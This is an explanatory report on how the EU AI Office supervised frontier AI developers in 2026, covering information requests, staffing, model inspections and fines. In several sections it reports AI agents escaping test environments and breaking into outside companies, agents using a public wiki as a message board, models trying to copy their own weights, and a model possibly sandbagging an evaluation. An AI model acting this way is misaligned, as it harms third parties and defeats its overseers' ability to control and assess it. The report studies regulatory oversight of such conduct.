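The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, soon after the cooperative year ended. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that not every provider had received a request because the Commission had already held close dialogue with some of them in recent months. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot check which companies were left out or whether those companies had already answered the same questions.

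### Access to new models in spring 2026

The first serious strain was over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities that the company had not released to the general public. The Commission wanted access to it. Anthropic had signed the Code, but the Code's reports only describe a model, so the Office had to ask for access as a favour.

LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed at a European Parliament hearing on 6 May 2026 that the Office had held discussions with Anthropic but had not gained access to Mythos. Sioli also said the Office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in the model. Without access, that analysis presumably relied on Anthropic's statements about Mythos and on other people's tests. The Office could therefore learn that the model was powerful,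 but could not check for itself how powerful it was or how well the safeguards worked.

At about the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Parliament does not supervise Anthropic under the AI Act, and the company was still talking to the AI Office, so the refusal, though it looked bad, does not show that Anthropic was avoiding the Office.

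George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, then wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. Osborne said that the company had also begun contacting member states. LaCasse's article describes an offer and continuing talks, although its headline refers to OpenAI granting access.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's offers were too similar to show that OpenAI was open with its regulator and Anthropic was not. Osborne described the purpose of OpenAI's offer as helping Europe defend its institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA. ENISA's job is also cyber defence, though it supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs.

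A defender runs the model on its own software to find and fix holes. A supervisor wants to check the developer's claims about the model and learn what it could do in the wrong hands, which may mean testing it with its refusals switched off. Neither offer, as these reports describe it, clearly included access for supervision. At the end of July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* still listed Mythos among the models that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to access.

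The Commission responded mainly by waiting. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the enforcement powers started in August, the Commission would ensure it received access "if needed". Virkkunen made the same point in a written reply to a member of the Parliament. The Next Web reports that the Commission also promised a blueprint for structured access to models, as part of a plan on cybersecurity and AI.

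People disagree about whether the wait was dangerous. At the hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already using weaker models to repair their own systems, and expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, wanted less attention to Mythos and more to basic security measures, which help against any model. These are good reasons to think that access to Mythos was not the most urgent priority for Europe's cyber defence, but they do not help a supervisor judge whether the developer assessed the risks properly. Sioli also expected other models to reach similar abilities soon, so the Office would probably face the same problem again with another company.

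### The July 2026 test incidents

In the second case, developers provided information without the Office having to ask. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

The next day, two days before the Commission's powers began, its officials briefed reporters. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes one official as saying that both providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". The companies were due to send more information, and the Commission would then see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

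Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". This is compatible with the official's account, because OpenAI could have told the Commission privately while members of the Parliament, national authorities and the public knew nothing until the company published its post. The official did not say how long before publication the warnings came, and a few hours' notice would be much less useful than a few weeks'.

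The Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for smaller technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response to the OpenAI incident had been "silence". Informal supervision predictably draws this criticism because outsiders cannot see it. If officials were on the phone to OpenAI that week, it would have looked to Parliament as if they were doing nothing. According to 高, Benifei used the incident to call on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

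It is also unclear whether the duty to report serious incidents required the companies to tell the Commission, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that described enforcement as uncertain in the Hugging Face breach for this reason. Informal contact was probably convenient for both sides, because the companies could share what they knew without conceding that the Act applied, and the Office could ask questions without first proving that it did.

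The informal phase lasted about ten weeks. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German wire report, reported that the Commission was demanding information from both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, reports that the Office changed its approach because it had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

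*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. In October, the Commission was still seeking this basic fact about an incident in July. The companies may not have known the answer, or they may have given one that the Office wanted in a formal reply, which it could rely on because a misleading reply to a formal request can lead to a fine.

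In late November, Uuk reported that the Commission was also asking about the number of incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about monitoring widened the exchange beyond the two July accidents that had started it.

By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings that month or in January, on the theory that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was reading the answers.

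The July incidents are a fair test of supervisory dialogue because both companies had strong reasons to look cooperative. The dialogue gave the Commission valuable early notice but, in the AI Office's reported view, not enough detail.

### How many people the AI Office has

Published figures for the Office's staff range from 34 to 145, mainly because they count different groups.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
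| --- | --- | --- |
| 145 | The whole AI Office, in six teams | Commission official, in Soares |
| More than 140 | The whole AI Office | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team | Commission official, in Soares |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates the most advanced models | The Next Web |
| 38 | The AI safety team | Commission official, in Soares |
| Over 40 | The AI safety unit | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
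| About 40 | The AI safety unit | New York Times, in Uuk |

The figures of 36, 38 and about 40 almost certainly describe the same unit. People join and leave, and some counts may include temporary staff. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen. By the official's figures, the safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, about half the Office.

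The safety team, which has 38 people, is easily confused with a proposed group of 38 additional staff, though the matching numbers are probably a coincidence. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, an Associated Press story from 31 July, describes the additional staff as a new team that would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares reports more precisely that the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The new staff therefore seem not to have started work by the time enforcement began.

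If the budget goes through, the Office will gain 38 people, growing by about a quarter to 183. The safety unit may get far fewer of them, because the Commission wants the new posts for the Office's enforcement tasks in general, which have multiplied. The Commission says the Office also enforces the transparency rules and the bans on certain AI practices if an AI system's provider also made the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

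The Office can draw on outside help from the 60 members of the Scientific Panel and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom it has appointed as its lead scientific adviser. Employees, customers and businesses that build on a model can also report suspected breaches through new online tools. These reports can contain information that a developer would never volunteer, but the Office's staff still have to read each one and decide how to respond.

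Most outsiders who have commented think the AI Office has too few resources. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That is more than twice the current staff of the safety and compliance teams combined. Five members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the Office's resources did not appear to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". LaCasse cites an April Politico report that officials within the Office also considered it understaffed and too low in the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

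One of the five, the German conservative Axel Voss, later complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He partly blamed the Commission's working methods, which he considers unsuited to such a fast-moving field. If he is right, more staff would only partly fix the problem.

### What a small staff can follow up

If ten companies have systemic-risk models and 40 people in the safety unit supervise them, there are four people per company. Those four have to read a Framework and perhaps several Model Reports, deal with six-monthly updates, and know enough about biology, hacking, manipulation and loss of control to spot a weak argument. Some will also manage evaluators, prepare taskforce meetings and write guidance.

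Four capable people can do quite a lot by reading documents and asking questions. They can compare a Model Report with the public system card, and request more samples from a test whose score looks odd. They could ask OpenAI whether its confidential Framework is stricter than the public summary. They can pursue one serious incident for months, as the Office has done since July.

The AI Office cannot repeat the main evaluations for every release. It also cannot easily find out about a test that the company considered but never ran, or confirm from a document how much computing went into a model. An open letter of November 2026, which Uuk summarises, is mainly about this problem. Its signatories, who include three civil-society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the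 capacity to verify claims about computing and test results.

Because its staff is small, the Office must also choose which developers to question. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that took part in an earlier open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Touzet suggested that it could start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot".

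That advice is sensible, but it has been harder to follow since the summer because two public incidents at two companies have taken up officials' time for more than four months. A third developer running equally risky tests would have given the Office much less reason to contact it if it had been luckier or less open about what happened.

### What each side gains from informal exchange

Dialogue mainly saves the AI Office time. Officials can learn of a problem before it reaches the press, and an engineer can explain in an hour what would take them weeks to work out from documents. The Office can also raise subjects that the Act may not cover, such as a model still in testing. For a staff of this size, a developer that answers willingly is far easier to supervise than one that makes the Office draft a legal request for every document.

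Through dialogue, a developer learns what the Office expects while it can still change its tests or its report. It may avoid a formal request, as some evidently did in August. It also builds a record of good faith, which helps under the Code, for example when the company needs extra time to deliver a full Model Report. Signatories also have some influence over the Code. The European Commission undertakes to review it at least every two years and to share any changes with them, and they can withdraw at any time. The threat of withdrawal gives them little leverage, though, because a company that withdrew would still have all its duties under the Act and could expect more questions.

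Dialogue also carries risks for both sides. The Office may come to depend on the goodwill of the companies it supervises, and outsiders cannot check an understanding reached on a call. Christoph warns that if dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them. Developers cannot be sure what consequences an honest conversation will have. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents early, and both may now face formal proceedings. A company's lawyers might take that as a reason to say less next time, although keeping quiet about a serious incident could break the law.

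## Formal requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, developers are legally required to answer a formal request for information from the AI Office, and a bad reply can lead to a fine.

### What Article 91 requires

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. A provider that never wrote the documentation has to say so. The additional information could include test logs, contracts with evaluators or internal emails, because the Act does not limit it to particular types of document.

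According to the European Commission's text of the article, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. There is no minimum deadline. The stated purpose helps the people searching for the answer judge which records are relevant.

The provider or its representative must supply the answer. For a company, this means the people authorised to represent it by law or by its own statutes. Lawyers authorised by the company can also reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for any mistakes. A safety researcher may therefore write most of an answer without having the authority to submit it.

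Under Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because negligence is enough, a company can be liable for a careless mistake. Article 101 has no separate provision for late answers, but a company that misses the deadline has probably failed to comply with the request.

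*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for fines, lets the European Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so a request for information does not mean that it has opened a case. The Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### What "simple request" means in law

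The AI Office gave its first requests the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Article 91 contains no such category.

The phrase "formal request for information" comes from other EU laws. Under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but it can fine a company for not answering only if it requested the information by formal decision.

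The AI Act does not make this distinction. Its list of what a request must contain closely resembles the Digital Services Act's list for simple requests, but Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. A developer would therefore be unwise to take the title to mean that answering is optional. In June, Virkkunen said that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August (Pisonero Hernández).

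In practice, the Commission may still give a company a second chance to answer before fining it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine for not responding. This is close to how the older laws work, but nothing in Article 91 guarantees a second request.

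### The first round in August 2026

The press gives two dates for the first requests because the Commission sent them before confirming them. According to Mätzler, the Commission sent them on Monday 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv published an interview in which Virkkunen said that the Commission had used the powers that week. That afternoon, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

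Another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said one strand of the requests covered safety and security and the other covered copyright and transparency. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions and that "some" developers of the most advanced models received safety questions. This fits Mätzler's account that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission has not published how many companies received safety questions.

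The Commission sent the copyright requests because many providers had published only a sketchy summary of their training content, or none. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Virkkunen explained that, in the safety strand, the Commission left out some developers with which it was already in close dialogue. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a similar report from the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. A safety request in August may therefore have meant only that the Office knew little about the company, not that it suspected a problem.

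This was a sensible way to use a small staff. Oddly, though, the developers that had talked most to the Office might face no specific penalty for incomplete answers, while less familiar companies had to answer under threat of a fine. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request.

### The four safety questions

Euractiv's report describes four subjects in the safety strand. Companies divide the work differently, so this table lists only the likely teams. It also lists the evidence a careful regulator would probably want to see.

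| Question | Who probably holds the answer | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does the company prevent theft of the model? | Information security staff, with the engineers who run the test environments | Lists of who can copy the model's parameters, results of simulated break-ins, limits on outgoing network traffic, records of access to data centres |
| How much access do external evaluators get? | The frontier-risk team, with the lawyers who negotiate the contracts | Contracts, dates of access, exact model versions, and whether evaluators could test without safeguards |
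| What happens to safety recommendations from outside? | The frontier-risk team and the executives who approve releases | Each recommendation, with the decision, the reason and the date |
| How does the company monitor use after release? | The team that handles misuse | Descriptions of the filters, measured rates of missed cases, samples of flagged use, records of suspended accounts |

Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans "or AI" from stealing a model. Ordinary security keeps intruders out, but a model that tries to copy its own parameters to another computer is already inside the developer's systems. The developer's evidence therefore has to cover what the model can access during a test as well as who can enter the building.

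Virkkunen made this clearer on 9 October, when remarks to the Scientific Panel included, under the security topic, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Virkkunen listed three topics rather than four, probably because "external evaluation" combines evaluators' access with the response to their recommendations.

The question about recommendations is probably the hardest to answer after the fact. A security team can rerun a simulated break-in before the deadline, and a misuse team can extract new figures from its logs. But if an evaluator proposed a safeguard in a meeting six months earlier and nobody wrote down why the company rejected it, the frontier-risk team can only ask people what they remember and label the answer as recollection.

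Signatories had some warning about the fourth question, because the Office had covered this kind of monitoring at the July taskforce meeting, five weeks before it sent the requests.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In September, it was not publicly known whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests for information. At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies but, according to Cornelißen, did not say whether either had received one.

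By then, incidents other than the July break-ins had also become public. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about it. On the day of the briefing, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Regnier would not say when the report on the wiki had arrived. The timing matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Regnier also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

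Virkkunen finally named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with the German news agency dpa, published on 9 October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that she also mentioned several Chinese companies that had received binding requests. On 14 October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations.

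These were probably new requests, though the evidence is not conclusive. The main evidence that they were part of the August round is that the topics in Virkkunen's October speeches match the August questions, and that Inside IT presents the two names as a detail missing from the earlier announcement of more than 30 recipients. But Virkkunen named no companies in the Dublin speech that Euronews quoted, so that speech may have been about the August round in general.

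The evidence for a separate round is stronger. The Commission said in August that it was leaving out developers it was in close dialogue with, and these two companies appear to fit that description. The Office also reportedly found their voluntary documents insufficient, which would be a reason for new requests. Bloomberg, as relayed by Stanciuc, dates the requests to October and links them to the incidents. If that is right, the Commission sent them in the first nine days of the month, before the dpa interview came out. Either company could also have received copyright questions in August.

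In late November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had requested "additional information" from both companies. It is unclear whether this was another formal request or a fuller description of the October requests. Both accounts include the question of who in the EU was affected. The question of whether new models are becoming harder to monitor looks more like a later addition. It may have come from the Scientific Panel, which, according to the European Commission, held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, monitoring and self-improving AI systems.

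Both companies had replied by 4 December, and no proceedings were open on that date. The Commission has not published the questions or the replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies answered in full or disputed its right to ask.

The companies also had to keep their answers consistent across regulators. Axios reported that on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent both of them demands for documents on safety incidents.

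### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research prototypes.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, quotes Scannell as saying that the law never envisaged agents escaping during tests. Scannell also thinks it is a stretch to argue that an agent's escape means the company has put it into service.

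An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected some of its customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the Commission might want to act, but it does not identify the duty that the companies broke. Most of the Act's duties for models depend on a provider supplying a model on the EU market. A model that breaks into a server there affects the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone. Article 2's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that description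 well.

Bloomberg's sources described a more promising theory, a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The European Commission says the duty to notify it of a new model also starts during development. OpenAI and Anthropic already had systemic-risk models on the market, and the Commission could argue that weak test environments show a failure in how they manage risk across all their models.

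Scannell's side can reasonably reply that Article 55 covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that the definition excludes research prototypes. If the exclusion applies to everything a company does before launch, Article 55's reference to development would cover little more than risks that remain in a model after release. The reply would be weaker for a model already on sale when the company tested it.

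The Commission's second argument is better than the laboratory comparison, but it is unclear whether it would survive a challenge in the EU courts. The dispute helps to explain the questions, because the Commission needs to know whether an incident affected anyone in the EU before it can use the official's theory. The wiki in Graz may matter because it gives at least one incident an apparent link to the EU. OpenAI filed an incident report about it, but this does not settle whether the Act applies, since a cautious company might report an incident even if it believed that the Act did not apply.

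A developer would take a risk by refusing to answer on the ground that the Act does not cover testing. The Commission may ask for information it needs to assess compliance, and the security staff, environments and procedures used for testing usually serve released models too. If the developer lost the argument, it would have failed to comply with a request.

### One invented question, from receipt to reply

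All the details in this example are invented. It uses the imaginary company that launched its model on 1 March 2027, and assumes the company is American.

On Monday 5 April, the company's EU representative receives a request with 12 questions to answer by 30 April. Question 7 reads: "For each external evaluator that tested the model before release, describe the access provided, list the safety recommendations received and state what action was taken."

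The legal department first stops the automatic deletion of relevant emails and chat messages. It checks the request's legal basis and purpose, then gives question 7 to a member of the frontier-risk team, who has to find the records and note where each fact came from.

By the end of the week, the team has found two evaluators and 14 recommendations. Engineering records show that the company carried out nine before launch. It rejected three others and has written reasons for each rejection. The last two appear in the notes of a video call, and nobody can find a decision on either.

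The Model Report says that both evaluators tested "the model", but according to the logs, one of them had access to a checkpoint from two weeks before the final version. The difference may be harmless, but the answer would be incomplete without it.

In the first draft, the company says that it "carefully considered all recommendations". A lawyer asks for proof, and the risk team has none for the two recommendations from the call. The second draft gives the checkpoint's version number and lists all 14 recommendations. In it, the company says that it has found no record of a decision on two of them, is now assessing both and will send the result by 31 May.

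This answer is uncomfortable because the Code requires signatories to record key decisions, and the company has just told the regulator about two possible gaps. The vague sentence would have been worse, because the evaluators have their own notes and the Office could ask them what they recommended.

The team attaches the contracts, access logs and list of decisions, and marks the passages that contain business secrets. If the documents later enter the Commission's file in proceedings to impose a fine, outside lawyers and experts for the company under investigation may be able to read them under strict conditions, even if that company is a competitor. The risk team confirms the facts, and a director authorised to represent the company signs the reply on 28 April. If the search had taken longer, the company could have asked for more time, but Article 91 gives it no right to an extension.

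### Complaints, whistleblowers and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office can also base its questions on tips from people who know something a developer has not reported. According to Mätzler, its new online tools include separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model.

Downstream providers often notice practical faults first. One might find that a new version of a model ignores a safety setting described in its documentation, and the Office could then ask when the developer learned of the fault. Article 89 also gives downstream providers a formal right to complain. If a complaint leads to proceedings that could result in a fine, the Commission must let the complainant give its views before closing them without one.

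Whistleblowers can tell the Office what happened inside the company. Suppose an employee of the imaginary company remembers that managers did discuss the two missing recommendations and rejected them to avoid delaying the launch. The signed reply would then be wrong, and the Office would have reason to ask who searched for the records and whom they spoke to. A risk team can reduce this risk by asking everyone who attended the call before writing that no record exists.

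The Scientific Panel can prompt requests too. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can approve an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to demand information. The panel can also seek information for its own work if at least a third of its members (20 of 60) agree. The Commission can share the answers the panel needs, with due regard for trade secrets.

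According to the Euronews report, experts at the panel's October meeting were concerned that many incidents may go unreported. Requests about specific incidents do little to solve that problem, because the Office has to hear of an incident before it can ask about it.

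## Model inspections, corrective measures and fines

When written answers are not enough, the AI Office can test a developer's model itself (Article 92 of the AI Act). The Commission can also require the developer to fix problems or take the model off the EU market (Article 93), and it can fine the company (Article 101).

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Neither the AI Act nor the regulation contains a checklist for developers. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm CMS, stresses "early engagement and procedural readiness" in general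 terms. More specific preparations, such as a secure room for inspectors or an archive of old test logs, are inferences from the rules.

### When the Office can inspect a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for an inspection, which the Act calls an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate EU-level risks from a systemic-risk model, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It does not have to request documents before this second kind of evaluation. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

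Two trade associations wanted the Commission to take more steps before inspecting a model. In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology industry group CCIA Europe asked the Commission to make model access a last resort. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted a compulsory structured dialogue before every access request. The final regulation contains neither requirement. The Office still probably won't skip the dialogue often, because the Commission describes dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when dialogue is not sufficient.

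A request for access takes much the same form as a request for information, but must also give reasons. The company's legal representatives are again responsible for complying. An engineer can create the accounts, but someone with authority has to approve them, so it helps to name both people in advance.

### What inspectors can see

The European Commission's implementing regulation requires each access decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work it handles in a given time). These details matter because evaluators may need to run the same hacking test thousands of times, and a normal customer's usage limits could turn a day of testing into weeks. A developer would need spare computing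 power and a technical contact who can fix a broken connection quickly.

Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It can include:

- an API or internal access
- the source code and the model's weights, which are its trained parameters
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model

The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the wording allows it to go further. The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. This arguably requires turning off automatic account bans for people who ask about weapons.

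Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) asked for explicit access to versions of the model without safeguards (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The final regulation does not mention such versions. But a developer's own staff usually need them to measure dangerous capabilities, so employee-level access would probably cover them.

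Uuk argues for deep access mainly because outside testers can miss things when they only send prompts and read replies. METR warned in 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging", which means the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Evaluators who have the model's weights can study its internal activity or train it further to see whether a hidden ability appears.

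BSA argued that access to weights goes beyond what an evaluation needs. Weights are valuable targets for foreign states and organised crime, and other rules require developers to guard them closely. If the EU can demand them, governments with weaker security may do the same. BSA added that the Code of Practice lets developers offer external evaluators an API, on-site testing or secure hardware instead. It asked the Commission to remove weights, source code and employee-level access from the list, but the Commission kept all three.

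Giving the Commission access to model weights raises a serious security concern. But the Commission sets the conditions of access, and could have its evaluators work on locked-down machines at the developer's offices instead of copying the weights to a government server. A developer that has already built and tested such a setup is in a much better position to propose it than one that starts when the Commission's decision arrives.

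Hosting is a harder problem because many models run on other companies' cloud platforms, and BSA warned that a provider may have no legal authority to let inspectors in. Copies of an openly released model may run on thousands of computers that the provider has no connection to. The final regulation still refers simply to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Providers that rent computing should therefore check whether their contracts allow a regulator to visit.

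### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this power because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

BSA replied that without logs, a provider could not verify that inspectors had used its code or weights only for the stated purpose. It proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on. CCIA Europe added that providers need logs to meet their cybersecurity duties under Article 55.

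The industry has a good point, and the July break-ins strengthen it. A developer running a capable hacking agent needs to know at once if the agent leaves the test environment, no matter who conducts the test. However, the Commission can disable logging only to the extent necessary, so one compromise would be for the provider to stop recording the Commission's prompts and results but keep its alarms on outgoing network connections. This would be easier for a developer that has already separated the two kinds of logging.

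### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through a procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also look at earlier appointments by the Commission and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, though a past contract does not automatically rule an expert out. Each expert makes a declaration of interest.

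These tests are looser than those of some other EU bodies. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations of interests covering the preceding five. But Uuk accepts that few people can evaluate a frontier model and that experience at a developer is useful. Uuk proposed disregarding past ties until August 2028 and then applying stricter limits.

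A developer that thinks an expert is unsuitable can send the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is a high standard of proof. CCIA Europe also worried about the same expert evaluating several competitors, which the regulation does not forbid. A developer can prepare with little effort by keeping an up-to-date list of every evaluator it has paid, funded or given free computing, so that it can raise a conflict quickly.

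### Corrective measures

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine.

The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

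Article 93's list of measures oddly omits compliance with Article 55, which contains the main safety duties, so the Commission seems to need an inspection before it can order a specific safeguard. Yet the article sets no such condition for the most severe measure, removing a model from the market. A developer facing withdrawal without an inspection would almost certainly argue that it was disproportionate.

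To try to avoid an order, a provider could offer a binding commitment, such as limiting hacking functions to customers whose identity it has verified. Test results showing that the restriction works would make the offer more convincing, and a risk team could produce such results in advance for its most important safeguards.

To withdraw a model, the developer needs a way to block it in the EU without disrupting other regions, an earlier version customers can move to, and a list of companies that build on the model. Recall is much harder for an openly released model, because the developer cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

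The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find, on a first look at the evidence, that the provider broke the Act. It can then keep the model off the market.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the power to impose interim measures. It argued that EU law grants them only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act it implements. It also complained that providers had no right to be heard first. Article 93 weakens the first argument, since it already covers restricting and withdrawing models. The second is stronger, and the final text does not address it. Uuk supported interim measures and wanted them to remain available after proceedings open,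 but the Commission did not make that change either.

An interim measure could leave a developer very little time to block a model in the EU, so the developer needs a working plan in advance. Rehearsing the plan once a year would probably be enough to find the customers and services it missed.

### From preliminary findings to a decision

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer. The Commission can ignore a late answer. Before the deadline, the provider may request an extension, with reasons, but the Commission decides whether to grant it.

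The answer must be in writing and no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that only supply evidence. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, which it described as standard in competition cases, but the regulation provides neither.

To reconstruct a test from the previous year in only three weeks, the risk team would need an archive with the exact model version, the test code, the outputs and the reasons for important decisions. A developer with records in Chinese would also have to supply translations into an EU language.

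Documents sent to the Commission electronically need a qualified electronic signature, a type that meets strict EU requirements, and they count as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges them. A file containing malware does not count as received, although the sender gets a chance to correct the problem. This rule could affect a cyber team whose evidence includes working attack code, so the team should agree on a safe way to send it with the Commission first.

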